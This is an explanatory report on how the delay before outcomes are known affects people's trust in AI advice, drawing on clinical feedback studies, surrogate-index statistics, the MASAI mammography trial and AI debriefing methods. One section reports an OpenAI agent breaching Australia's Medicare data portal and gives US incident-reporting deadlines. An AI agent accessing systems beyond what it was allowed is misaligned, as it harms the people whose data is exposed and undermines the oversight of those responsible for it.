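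The last design choice is whether to report successes. Emergency clinicians told Strauss and colleagues that the news they got was mostly bad, and one said: "I get feedback if someone complains or dies." Clinicians in *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* said they often heard about a patient only when treatment had failed and the patient came back. Of the 24 doctors in the LOOP survey, 18 wanted both good and bad news and six wanted only bad. All three of LOOP's events are bad outcomes, but it also lists every patient the clinician has seen, so she can compare the number of bad outcomes with the total.

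Before using LOOP, the twelve clinicians in the study underestimated how many of their recent patients had died in hospital and overestimated how many had needed a higher level of care. With LOOP, they found three counts for the past 30 days, including these two, in about a minute. They had previously spent a median of 1.5 hours a week following up on patients. The study tested whether LOOP was easy to use, not whether it improved their decisions.

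### What changes when clinicians learn the outcome

Feedback can make doctors' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* warns that misjudged confidence can harm patients, because overconfident doctors may stop considering other diagnoses too early and underconfident ones may order unnecessary tests. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, 125 Dutch interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays with or without feedback, then all diagnosed ten more without it. Confidence accounted for 5% of the variation in accuracy among interns who had received no feedback, 12% among those told whether they were right, and 19% among those also told why. Diagnoses also improved with feedback, so it is unclear whether the interns became better at judging their own accuracy. The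 study gave feedback during practice and did not test the effect of delaying it.

The best evidence that news of a real outcome changes behaviour comes from a randomised trial in San Diego County. The county medical examiner sent letters to clinicians who had prescribed opioids to a patient in the year before the patient's fatal overdose, while a control group of clinicians with similar patients received no letter. Opioid prescribing fell by 9.7% in the three months after the letters. *Effect of Prescriber Notifications of Patient's Fatal Overdose on Opioid Prescribing* (Doctor, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) reports a one-year follow-up of 809 of the clinicians. Between months 4 and 12, prescribing fell 7.1% more in the letter group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 13.8%).

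Weekly prescribing per clinician fell by about 60% in the letter group between the year before the letters and months 4 to 12, but it also fell by about 57% in the control group. Without the control group, the county could have credited the letters with a decline that was mostly due to something else.

The trial also can't isolate the effect of learning the outcome, because the letter included safe-prescribing guidelines, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Informing clinicians of a patients fatal overdose changes their prescriber behavior*. Doctor and colleagues add that clinicians may have responded to an instruction from an authority or to the sense that someone was watching them. Many letters probably went to clinicians whose prescriptions had not caused the death, since an average of about five clinicians had prescribed to each patient who died and illicit drugs contributed to about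 a quarter of the deaths.

Research on feedback for ambulance staff is more extensive but less focused on outcomes. *Types and effects of feedback for emergency ambulance staff* (Wilson, Janes and colleagues, 2023) combined studies of feedback and found an average improvement of half a standard deviation in quality of care and professional development. However, only one of the 42 studies of feedback programmes tested feedback on patient outcomes alone, and four more combined it with other feedback. Most gave feedback on how well staff had followed procedures. The studies varied greatly, many did not account for other explanations, and the reviewers used the largest effect when a study reported several of the same kind. The average is therefore weak evidence of what outcome notification would achieve.

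Staff still want this information. In the UK diaries, they wanted to know the patient's outcome in 78% of the entries about missing feedback, but outcomes made up only 42% of the feedback they received. They reflected on what they had done right or wrong after 62% of that feedback. They reported a change in practice after only 8%, though good news may not call for any change.

These studies mostly compare people who received feedback with people who didn't, or with the same staff before they received it. They don't show how much hearing a month sooner helps, and none of them measured trust in an AI.

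### Alerts that report only failures

A system that reports only failures could teach people to trust an AI too little. Suppose a loan officer starts with an estimate that the AI is right 80% of the time, as if she had already seen it get 8 of 10 recommendations right. The AI then gets 90 of 100 right. If she hears about every outcome, her estimate rises to 98/110, or 89%. If she hears about only the ten failures and counts only what she hears, it falls to 8/20, or 40%.

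But failure alerts can also correct over-trust, depending on which outcomes people already see. A doctor sees the patients whose pain improves but may not learn that one who stopped coming died of an overdose. In NIH's *Learning about fatal opioid overdoses changes prescribing behavior*, trial leader Jason Doctor argues that telling doctors about these deaths gives them a clearer picture.

People should learn of the same share of an AI's successes as of its failures. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a user normally hears about half of its successes but only a tenth of its failures. The AI looks 98% reliable to her. Alerts that raised the share of failures she hears about to half would make it look 90% reliable, which is correct. Alerts for every failure would make it look only 82% reliable. In lending, where failures usually surface first, faster failure alerts alone would make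 the existing bias worse.

Reporting only failures can still work if every failure triggers an alert by a known date, because the absence of an alert by then means the decision succeeded. If LOOP's links were complete, a clinician who had heard nothing 72 hours after discharge could conclude that the patient had not come back. She would still have to count the cases that produced no alert, and few people will do that for thousands of decisions.

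An alert about a default could also show how many of the loans approved on the AI's advice that month have been repaid, have defaulted or are still open, so the recipient doesn't have to count them. To avoid bias from unresolved cases, it should highlight the success rate for a month old enough that nearly all its loans have been repaid or defaulted. The medical studies did not compare such alerts with alerts that report only failures. The overdose trial shows that clinicians prescribed less after learning of an overdose, but not whether some patients then went without opioids they needed.

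### When an AI agent causes harm

Reporting delays also affect trust in AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026). The breach had already happened, so the delay was entirely in finding out about it. Some of that time may have passed before anyone noticed the breach, and the rest before someone told the government.

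Some US states now set deadlines for such reports. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days. Either limit would be much shorter than the wait in Australia, but a deadline does little if the developer is slow to discover the incident. The laws also cover only critical incidents. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, so a similar case might not qualify.

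Under these laws, authorities learn about incidents, but the people who use the agent may never hear of them. An office that gives the same agent access to its customer files could keep trusting it as much as before. Even if the office hears about an incident, it also needs to know how many similar tasks the agent completed without harm, because one breach in a hundred tasks justifies much less trust than one in ten million.

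### Early substitutes and the condition they must meet

When the outcome is years away, an office can use an early substitute, a measure available soon after the decision. A lender might look at missed payments in the first six months instead of waiting five years for repayment. LOOP's events are substitutes too, since a return within 72 hours only suggests that something was wrong with the original decision.

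Statisticians call such a measure a surrogate. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, explain how to combine several of them into a prediction of the final outcome. The key condition, from the statistician Ross Prentice, is

$$W \perp Y \mid S, X$$

Here $W$ is the decision or policy under test, such as which AI model the lender uses, $S$ is the early measure, $Y$ is the final outcome, and $X$ is what the lender knew beforehand. The formula means that once $S$ and $X$ are known, $W$ gives no further information about $Y$. In practice, this requires the decision to affect the final outcome only through the early measure.

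The method needs two more assumptions. The lender must compare the models fairly, for example by assigning applications to them at random. And the early measure must predict the final outcome in the same way for new cases as it did for the old ones. The lender can then use old loans to calculate the surrogate index, which is the expected final outcome for each early result:

$$\mu(s,x) = E[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\,]$$

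Suppose that 40% of old loans with an early missed payment eventually defaulted, compared with 5% of the rest. Under the current AI model, 10% of loans have an early missed payment, so the index predicts that 8.5% will default. A new model lowers early missed payments to 6% and the predicted default rate to 7.1%, so it looks better after six months.

Now suppose the new model favours loans with low initial payments that rise in the third year. Among its borrowers with no early missed payment, 8% eventually default instead of 5%. The true default rate is then 9.9%, higher than under the current model. The choice of model has affected defaults through the later payments, which the early measure doesn't capture.

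The lender can't detect this problem from early data because, as Athey and colleagues note, the surrogacy condition can't be tested when the final outcomes of the new cases are missing. They recommend that researchers check substitutes against completed studies and build a library of those that worked. They tested a substitute themselves using data from a job-training programme in California. They hid the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used data from three others to learn how early employment related to later employment. Six quarters of early data were enough to predict the programme's effect on average employment over nine years.

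A second danger is that a hidden factor influences both the early measure and the final outcome. Careful borrowers, for example, tend to pay on time at first and later. If an AI reminds careless borrowers to make their first payments, their early record will improve, but they won't become more careful. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that a prediction based on the early measure can then exaggerate the long-term benefit, even if the whole effect passes through that measure. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, the early measure improves while the final outcome gets worse. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes another way to estimate long-term effects when such hidden factors exist.

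Such reversals seem to be uncommon in online businesses. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from technology companies, who largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects are usually in the same direction. In 200 experiments at Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But two months is short compared with the life of a loan, and an early measure can lead to the same decision about launching a product without predicting the size of the effect.

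The exceptions often involved quality. Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months. An office that judges an AI adviser by how much its staff use it in the first month could be misled in the same way.

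The experts also preferred simple substitutes to elaborate ones, because people stop trusting a measure if nobody can explain why it changed. This supports giving loan officers a plain count of missed payments, but officers shouldn't treat each missed payment as an AI error. Of 1,000 loans under the current model in the example, 100 would have an early missed payment, and 60 of those borrowers would still repay. Another 45 borrowers would default without missing an early payment. Counting early missed payments as errors would put the AI's accuracy at 90%, close to the true 91.5%, but would mislead an officer about which recommendations were wrong.

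### Early and late results in breast screening

The Swedish Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial shows how an early substitute can compare with a later outcome. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which an AI system assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas.

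The number of cancers found at screening is available early. Interval cancers, which include tumours that the screening missed, come to light only later, between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the early results, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the later ones.

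| | With AI | Without AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |

AI-supported screening was clearly better in the early results, finding 29% more cancers with 44% fewer scan readings and no significant increase in false alarms. The later result also favored it, but the 12% reduction in interval cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial still met its main goal of showing that AI-supported screening did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%.

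The two measures also changed by different amounts. Screening with AI found about 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women. If all of these would otherwise have appeared as interval cancers, the interval rate would have dropped from 1.76 to about 0.3, but it dropped by only 0.21. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have surfaced later, perhaps at the next screening, or never have caused symptoms. Early detection can save lives when a cancer would have surfaced later, but detecting one that would never have caused symptoms, known as overdiagnosis, leads to unnecessary treatment.

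The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets as a sign of real benefit. The trial also found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. But only longer follow-up can show how many women benefited, and interval cancers are a substitute measure for deaths from breast cancer.

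Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Most of this rise comes from the early result, so it provides little separate confirmation. Even if the interval cancer rate had not changed, the extra cancers found at screening would have raised sensitivity to about 78%.

The MASAI trial compared two ways of screening and did not study radiologists' trust. A radiologist who saw only its early results would have had good reason to think the AI helped, but she could have expected a much larger fall in missed cancers than the trial later found.

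### The AI's record on similar cases

An office can also show people how often the AI was right on similar cases already resolved. This gives the officer relevant evidence when she has to decide, though it doesn't speed up the outcome of the current case.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with 272 people. Participants used census data to judge whether each of 40 individuals earned more than $80,000 a year, and most of them saw predictions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. A second model grouped the cases by where the AI tended to make mistakes. Some participants saw the AI's accuracy for the relevant group next to each prediction. Others saw a statement of the AI's overall accuracy, the AI's confidence, or only the prediction.

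The researchers deliberately included AI errors of two kinds, in equal numbers: some where confidence and accuracy on similar cases were low, which was a useful warning, and others where both were misleadingly high. The table shows how each kind of information changed the odds that people followed the AI, compared with seeing only its prediction.

| What people saw | Correct decisions | AI right | AI wrong, with a warning | AI wrong, misleadingly high figure |
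|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Prediction and AI's confidence | 82.5% | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

The similar-case record helped people follow good advice and reject errors that came with a warning, but it also made them more likely to follow the AI when the record was misleading. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) describes the same experiment for an audience of doctors and calls such records especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original data support this only in comparison with confidence scores, which misled people somewhat more, though that difference was not statistically significant. People followed those errors more often with the record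 than with no extra information.

The gain in correct decisions is also uncertain. People with the similar-case record did significantly better than people without AI, but the researchers recruited the group without AI separately. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, the gain was 2.5 percentage points, or roughly 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Everyone also learned after each decision whether it was right, so the experiment doesn't show how well such records work for people who are still waiting for outcomes. The records may matter more to people who have no other evidence.

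As with practice cases, a lender would have to calculate these records from loans the AI was not trained on. The AI in this experiment was right on 90% of its training cases but only 80% of new ones. The lender should also show how many cases each figure is based on. If the AI was right on 33 of 40 similar loans, its record is 82.5%, but with so few cases its true accuracy for that type of loan could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%.

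## Periodic debriefing on performance

A debriefing is a structured review, after a period of work, of what people decided, what happened and why. It can show a loan officer why an AI that was right about 33 of 40 similar loans was wrong about the other seven, which the count alone doesn't show.

Suppose staff at a lending office meet to review 200 loans whose outcomes are now known. The AI was wrong about 30 of them. An officer who heard about these errors one at a time over several months might blame each on bad luck. When she sees them together, she may notice that 18 of the 30 borrowers had recently changed jobs. She needs to check how common that is among all 200 borrowers. If 120 had changed jobs, the errors show no link to job changes, because the rate is 60% both among the errors and overall. If 30 had, the AI was wrong about 18 of those 30 but only 12 of the other 170.

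She can also compare the AI's results with her own first judgements, if the office's decision records include them. She can do all this when no applicant is waiting for an answer.

### Explanations after the event

People increasingly give automated systems their goals and limits in advance, and the systems act later, often somewhere else. Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher, calls these interactions displaced and proposes moving explanations away from the moment of action as well. Operators would learn how a system works before a mission and review its decisions afterwards. Fer and colleagues point out that this would suit military operators, who already debrief after each mission.

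*Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* (Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2022) draws on Miller's work to argue for debriefing on the grounds that people can spare little attention while they work. An AI may act too fast for anyone to read its reasons first, and reading them takes attention away from the task. People under a heavy workload also learn and remember less about how the system works.

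Barber and colleagues planned to apply the idea to a US Air Force system that proposes ways to stop small drones. The system didn't show operators why a particular response was unavailable. It could also act on its own in some conditions, which confused operators who didn't know what those conditions were. The proposed cycle starts with training and then repeats three stages: a briefing, the mission and a debriefing. At each stage, operators could see the system's goal, the reasons for it and the system's predictions of what will happen next. The predictions are particularly useful in a debriefing, because operators can compare them with what happened.

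Neither paper shows that this works, because neither reports experimental results. Miller proposes experiments, and Barber and colleagues present a design for one.

A lender can review the AI's reasons without waiting for outcomes. An officer who goes through last week's recommendations might find that the AI counted an applicant's income twice, a year before anyone knows whether the applicant will repay. But she can catch only mistakes that show in the reasons, and plausible reasons shouldn't raise her trust much without outcomes.

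When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI agents, it increasingly supplements their success rates with analysis of transcripts, which record an agent's instructions, reasoning and actions. According to AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, this helped its researchers better understand how agents fail and avoid mistaken claims about what agents can do.

### Feedback on the following day

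The soldier-search experiment by Fer and colleagues comes close to a test of periodic debriefing. Its 53 participants took part in five sessions, with two days between them. For each of the 30 images in a session, they had 30 seconds to decide whether it contained a soldier. They then saw the AI's recommendation for five seconds and had ten seconds to make a final decision. They rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 7 before the first image and after every ten images.

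The day after each session, every participant saw a ranking with their own score and the highest and lowest scores. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw how well they, the AI and their final decisions had done. A third group went over six cases from the session, with the correct answers and the AI's explanations. This review was the closest of the three to a debriefing.

As with practice cases, a small selection may give a poor idea of how often the AI is wrong. If an AI gets 27 of 30 images right and the six cases include all three errors, it will look right only half the time. People would also need to see the AI's overall score, which this group did not.

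Fer and colleagues used the data to build a model that predicts people's trust ratings. They tried six types of model and got the best results from a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no splits. It first explained 65% of the variance in trust. This rose to about 70% when they added running totals of past feedback, disagreements with the AI and decisions that matched its advice, and removed some unhelpful variables. The model's typical error was 0.65 points on the seven-point scale.

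To find out what the model depended on, they removed one variable at a time:

| Variable removed | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| None | 69.9% |
| Trust at the start of the experiment | 52.0% |
| Participant's identity | 60.7% |
| Type of feedback | 67.8% |
| How the AI's score compared with the participant's | 70.4% |
| How the AI did on the six explained cases | 70.5% |

Starting trust mattered most, followed by the participant's identity. The model had an identification number for each participant, so it could learn that person's usual level of trust. It might do much worse with someone new. The two variables recording what people had learned about the AI's performance did not help, and the final version left them out. Fer and colleagues think they didn't help because each variable was zero for everyone who didn't get that kind of feedback.

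In the model, people's trust was therefore fairly stable and depended heavily on where it started. The researchers left calibration to future work, so the model doesn't show that any kind of feedback brought trust closer to the AI's true reliability. They also excluded ratings from the first session because trust varied so much then, although a debriefing may have the most influence at that point.

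A comparison of the three groups would be more informative, although it would test kinds of feedback rather than lengths of delay. The researchers don't seem to have published one. The experiment was part of Vincent Fer's doctoral research, which was due to finish in October 2025, according to *PhD Vincent FER*, a page from Lab-STICC, the French laboratory where he worked.

### Separate scores for easy and hard cases

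Garston Liang, Jennifer Sloane, Chris Donkin and Ben Newell (2022) tested whether people learn to use an algorithm only where it helps. Students in Sydney judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, or whether a mammogram showed cancer. They knew the algorithm was right 70% of the time on both easy and hard images. People were right about 90% of the time or more on the easy images but did little better than chance on the hard ones, so it was best to use the algorithm only for hard images.

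In the first experiment, the algorithm's advice appeared automatically on some images. It raised accuracy by 13 percentage points on hard mammograms but by only two on easy ones, which suggests that people mostly followed it when they needed to. Participants got no feedback during the main task.

In the second experiment, 162 students had to press a key to see the advice, then wait a second for it. Some practised only on easy images and others on both kinds. After each block of 80 images, some students also saw a summary of how often they had been right on easy and on hard images. The table shows how often each group asked for advice.

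| | Summary after each block | No summary |
|---|---|---|
| Practised on easy and hard images | 27% | 21% |
| Practised on easy images only | 15% | 24% |

Practising on hard images made students more selective about when they relied on advice. In the main task, students who had practised this way asked for advice on 40% of the hard images, compared with 30% for the other students. Both groups asked for it on only 8% of the easy images.

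The summaries had no such clear effect. They significantly reduced requests among students who had practised only on easy images. Requests rose among the other students, but that increase could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that some students used the summaries to follow their own progress instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm.

In the third experiment, the summaries showed the algorithm's score next to the student's. About half of the 65 students also got a hint that they could get 70% of the hard images right if they used the algorithm on those images. Students with the hint asked for advice on 56% of hard images and students without it on 47%, but the difference was not significant. Requests on hard images rose during the experiment, but there was no group without summaries to compare against, so the rise may have come from experience alone. Neither group reached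 70% on the hard images. Some students said they wanted to compete with the algorithm.

Even so, the set-up shows why a debriefing should break results down by type of case. In practice, students were right on about 94% of easy images and 53% of hard ones. With equal numbers of each, that is 73.5% overall, which is higher than the algorithm's 70%. A student who saw only the overall scores would conclude that she should ignore the algorithm. But if she followed it on every hard image, she would be right about 82% of the time.

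These experiments compared summaries with no summaries and did not vary how long people waited for the summaries. The researchers also knew in advance which images people would find hard, an advantage few offices have.

### After-action review for AI

The US Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapted it for people who have to decide when to rely on an AI. The table shows the seven steps of AAR/AI, with a hypothetical example from a lending office. The reviewer repeats steps 3 to 6 for each decision or small group of decisions.

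| Step | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the rules | How will we do this review? | The officer will review 20 loans in two hours |
| 2. Explain the AI's objective | What is the AI trying to do? | Predict which borrowers will repay |
| 3. Say what should happen | What do you expect? | She rereads an application and expects the borrower to repay |
| 4. Identify what happened | What actually happened? | The AI recommended approval, and the borrower defaulted |
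| 5. Examine why | Why did it happen? | The AI relied on one unusually good year of income |
| 6. Learn from the decision | Would you let the AI make this decision for you? What would you change? | Only if the applicant's income is steady |
| 7. Learn from the whole review | What went well or badly, and what should we do differently? | Officers will check income over three years |

The order matters because the officer has to commit herself in step 3, before hindsight can colour her view.

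Dodge and colleagues first tried the method with 11 students, who watched an AI play a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II and reviewed every third round. Many said the questions kept their thinking organised, and only one said the method didn't help. Some found it repetitive.

The kind of explanation also mattered. In a second study, some participants saw only the AI's rating of each possible move. Others also saw its predictions of what would happen after each move. Some people who saw the predictions could point to errors in the AI's logic, while those who saw only the ratings could say only that they disagreed with its strategy. Both studies were small and mainly collected people's comments.

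Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) ran a stronger test in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. They randomly assigned 65 experienced strategy-game players to look for errors in the AI's reasoning with or without the review method. Everyone watched the AI lose a game and saw the same diagrams of its predictions at two points in the game. The diagrams contained ten known errors. In one, the AI predicted two new soldiers of a certain type from a building that could produce only one.

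| | With the review method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified a real error | 18% | 12% |

The review method helped people find about three times as many errors. It multiplied the odds of finding any particular error by 5.9, which Khanna and colleagues describe as making people almost six times as likely to find it. The increase in likelihood is smaller than that. For example, if 10% of people find an error without the method, about 40% find it with the method, which is four times as many.

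People who used the method still missed more than three-quarters of the ten errors, and most of the problems they reported were not among those ten. They also spent more time on the task, so some of the benefit may have come from looking for longer. The researchers had exaggerated some of the errors because people in earlier trials rarely noticed them, so errors in a real system may be harder to find.

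The experiment did not measure trust or reliance. Someone who finds more errors might learn when to doubt an AI, or might start to doubt all its decisions. The experiment also did not involve delayed outcomes, since people reviewed the AI's decisions during the game. But the errors were visible in the AI's reasoning, so people could in principle have found them without knowing who won. Lenders could look for similar errors in an AI's reasoning about loans that are still open.

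### Does debriefing improve performance?

There is much more research on debriefing people about their own work. A 2013 meta-analysis by Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples and found that debriefing improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average. At that size, the average person or team with debriefing does better than about 75% of those without it. Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur (2021) found a larger average effect of 0.79 across 61 studies of after-action reviews.

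These results make debriefing a promising way to teach people about an AI, but the studies measured how well people and teams did their own tasks. Unlike a surgical team reviewing its own operation, a loan officer reviewing an AI's recommendations usually can't change the AI, so she has to change how much she relies on it and in which cases. Her decisions could also improve for reasons unrelated to trust, such as reading applications more carefully.

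Feedback can also make people perform worse. In 1996, Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 results from studies of many kinds of feedback. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, but it lowered performance in more than a third of the results. They proposed that feedback is less effective when it draws people's attention to themselves and away from the task.

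A debriefing on AI advice can easily make people's reliance on the AI less selective. Suppose a manager ranks officers by how much money they lost when they overruled the AI. An officer near the bottom may stop overruling it, even on the kinds of application where she is the better judge, and her figures might still improve. It would probably be safer to discuss which applications the AI misjudged and what in the files could have revealed the errors. All three groups in the soldier-search experiment saw a ranking, so the experiment can't show whether people learn more about an AI without one.

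### What late feedback does for memory

Some experiments suggest that delayed feedback can help memory. In one from 2007, Andrew Butler, Jeffrey Karpicke and Henry Roediger asked people to read short texts and take a multiple-choice test on them. People saw the correct answers to some questions immediately and to others after a delay. On a later test, they remembered more of the answers they had seen after a delay. The researchers attributed this to the gap before people saw the material again.

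A long wait for loan outcomes doesn't offer the same benefit, because a loan officer has to estimate how often the AI is right, not remember a fixed answer. The delays in the memory experiments were also short, and nobody made decisions that depended on the answers in the meantime. A loan officer keeps making decisions during the wait, and an outcome that arrives a year later can't improve them.

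The office can get the benefit of spacing without delaying feedback if it tells the officer about each outcome as soon as possible and reviews the case with her again at a later debriefing. She should have the original decision record in front of her both times.

### How often to hold a debriefing

A debriefing needs enough resolved cases to say anything reliable about the AI's accuracy. If the AI was right in a proportion $p$ of $n$ cases, the 95% margin of error is approximately

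$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose that ten of an officer's cases resolve each week and the AI was right about 80% of them:

| Resolved cases | Time to collect them | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 weeks | 18 points |
| 60 | 6 weeks | 10 points |
| 200 | 20 weeks | 6 points |
| 1,000 | About 2 years | 2.5 points |

After two weeks, the AI's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 62% to 98%, so the officer couldn't tell an excellent system from one that is worse than she is. After 20 weeks, the range narrows to 74% to 86%. Four cases were enough to tell the advisers apart in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, but those advisers differed far more.

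Frequent debriefings on small batches can also create false alarms. An AI that is always 80% reliable has about a 9% chance of getting 13 or fewer of 20 cases right, which is an accuracy of 65% or lower. Over 12 such debriefings, there is a 66% chance that at least one will show a result that low. An officer who reacts to that result will under-trust a system that hasn't changed. If the office makes new rules after every bad fortnight, the next one will usually be better, and the office may credit the rules even though the AI's results would have returned to normal anyway.

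Waiting for 200 cases can prolong over-trust. If the AI's accuracy drops just after a debriefing, the officer may rely on it too much for another 20 weeks, on top of the time the outcomes take to arrive. Debriefings also delay feedback if people hear results only at the meeting. With a meeting every 20 weeks, people wait an extra ten weeks on average for each outcome. That lengthens a wait of 250 working days by 20%, but it would turn a wait of three days into one of more than two months. Doctors who can learn within days whether a patient came back shouldn't have to wait for a quarterly meeting.

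An office can avoid most of this conflict by separating the discussion of cases from the estimate of accuracy. Every two weeks, officers could review a few decisions and the AI's reasons, including some successes, without drawing conclusions from that fortnight's success rate. They could estimate accuracy from a running success rate over the latest 200 cases from months old enough that nearly all outcomes are known. Officers who use the same version of the AI can also pool their results. The whole office makes 50 decisions a day, so once outcomes arrive at that rate, it collects 200 outcomes in four days.

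Even 200 cases may be too few to judge the AI on a particular type of applicant. If 12% of applicants have irregular incomes, only 24 of the 200 cases involve them, and the margin of error around an accuracy of 80% is 16 points. The formula also assumes the cases are independent. If a factory closes and many of its workers default together, 200 loans may provide little more evidence than a few dozen unrelated ones, so the true margin is wider.

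The arithmetic shows how many cases are needed for a reliable figure, but not how often people need debriefing to keep their trust calibrated. Finding that out would require giving people the same outcomes at different intervals, which none of these experiments did.
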